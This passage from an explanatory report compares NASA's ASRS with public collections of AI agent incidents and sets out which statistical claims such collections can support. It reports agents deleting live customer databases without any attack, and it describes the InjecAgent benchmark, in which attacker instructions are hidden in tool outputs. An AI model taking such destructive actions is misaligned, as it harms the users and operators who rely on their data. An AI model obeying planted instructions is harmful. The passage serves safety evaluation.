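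The large number of ASRS reports has not removed selection bias. In a statistical summary covering 1988 to 1994, ASRS staff explained that they could not tell what proportion of all incidents was reported to them, or whether that proportion had stayed the same. They knew of two strong biases. About 96 percent of reports came from pilots and about 3 percent from controllers, so the database had many more records of pilots' errors than of controllers' errors. Computers at control centers were also very good at detecting aircraft that left their assigned altitude or track and came too close to others, so a disproportionate number of reports were about such errors.

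Collections of agent incidents have similar biases. Programmers write many of the community reports, and people notice an empty database more easily than a data leak with no visible effects.

The number of reports can change for reasons that have little to do with safety. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39 percent. The briefing gives no reason, but the fall was probably mostly due to the pandemic, which had grounded much of the world's air traffic.

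The FAA therefore advises against using ASRS data in general to estimate trends or how common different kinds of events are, but considers the reports very effective for identifying hazards that deserve further study. The National Research Council likewise found that voluntary reports cannot produce statistically valid measures of safety. It added that nobody had shown that changes in the rate of minor incidents predict changes in the rate of fatal accidents. A fall in agents' near misses would therefore be weak evidence that a disaster had become less likely.

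Voluntary reports can still give a minimum number of incidents. ASRS received reports of 34,404 cases between 1988 and 1994 in which an aircraft climbed or descended past its assigned altitude. ASRS staff concluded that at least that many had occurred, and pointed out that such a minimum is often all a decision maker needs. But NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency doesn't verify the reports, so the minimum isn't certain. Collections of AI agent incidents need even more care, because people post staged and edited screenshots. A minimum should include only incidents with good evidence, and duplicates should be merged before counting.

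NASA also tried to obtain real rates by surveying pilots. Reviewers for the National Academies found so many deficiencies in the project that they recommended against using its public data to estimate rates or trends. A survey of companies that use agents could avoid some of the bias in public reports, but only if its designers drew a proper sample and planned the analysis before the answers came in.

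Automatic records are another option. Some airlines analyze flight recorder data, which can cover every flight, not just those reported. For agents, the equivalent would be a review of all logs from a given period. Anthropic's review of its hacking tests had this kind of denominator for the tests, but not for ordinary use.

### Claims a collection can and cannot support

| Claim | Can a collection of public incidents support it? |
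|---|---|
| "Agents sometimes delete live databases without being attacked" | Yes, one well-documented case is enough |
| "This has happened at least 20 times" | Yes, with 20 confirmed cases and no duplicates |
| "This safety test omits a failure that has occurred" | Yes, by comparing the test's cases with the records |
| "A quarter of agent incidents cause harm" | Only as a description of that collection |
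| "Agents fail twice as often as last year" | No, this also requires figures on use and a correction for delay |
| "Vendor A's agents are safer than vendor B's" | No, this requires comparable use and equal openness |
| "Approval prompts prevent most losses" | No, this requires runs with and without the prompts |

Vendor rankings are especially misleading because, like counts of advisories, they can make companies that publish their flaws look worse than those that don't. Enkrypt AI says on AIR's website that the registry is unsuitable for deciding which vendor is worst.

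The same page describes other uses less carefully. It says that researchers can use AIR to measure trends, and that a claim such as "goal hijack accounts for most in-the-wild agent incidents" becomes a database query. A query can show this only for AIR's records, not for agent incidents in general. The paper by Kumar and colleagues explicitly rules out using AIR's category counts to estimate how common each kind of failure is.

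Their best example of a sound use is a comparison with InjecAgent, a benchmark (a standard set of tests) for AI agents. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys an attacker's instruction hidden in the material that a tool returns. It combines 17 tools that a user might employ with 62 attacks, which gives 1,054 cases. Kumar and colleagues matched these cases to AIR's 12 attack surfaces, the kinds of system involved in an incident:

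| Kind of system | InjecAgent cases |
|---|---|
| Enterprise assistant | 434 |
| Browser agent | 434 |
| Coding agent | 186 |
| The other nine kinds | 0 |

The matching required judgment, because InjecAgent runs every case in the same general-purpose test program. Kumar and colleagues based the matching on the kind of product in which each tool would normally appear. Classifying the test program itself would have put every case under one kind of system, an agent framework.

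A second result depends much less on such choices. Every InjecAgent case involves an attacker, but AIR has 92 records of failures without one, and 87 of those caused realized harm. An agent could therefore pass all 1,054 InjecAgent cases and still delete a customer's database while trying to help. InjecAgent was built to test prompt injection, so a good score isn't evidence that an agent is safe in ordinary use.

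Kumar and colleagues also developed a method for generating agent tests, so they have an interest in finding gaps in existing tests. But anyone can check this gap by looking for an InjecAgent case without an attacker. The conclusion also holds even if AIR is missing many failures, because a few well-documented failures are enough to show what InjecAgent omits.

Kumar and colleagues recommend covering such failures with tests that vary the agent's workload, permissions, system state and recovery options, without any hostile text. One such test could be based on the PocketOS case. The tester gives an agent a routine task in a simulated staging system, along with a token that also works on the simulated live system, and then makes the login fail. The tester records whether the agent asks for help, stops or deletes something, and whether the data can be restored. Repeating the test many times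 would give a failure rate for that task and setup, because the tester would know the number of runs.
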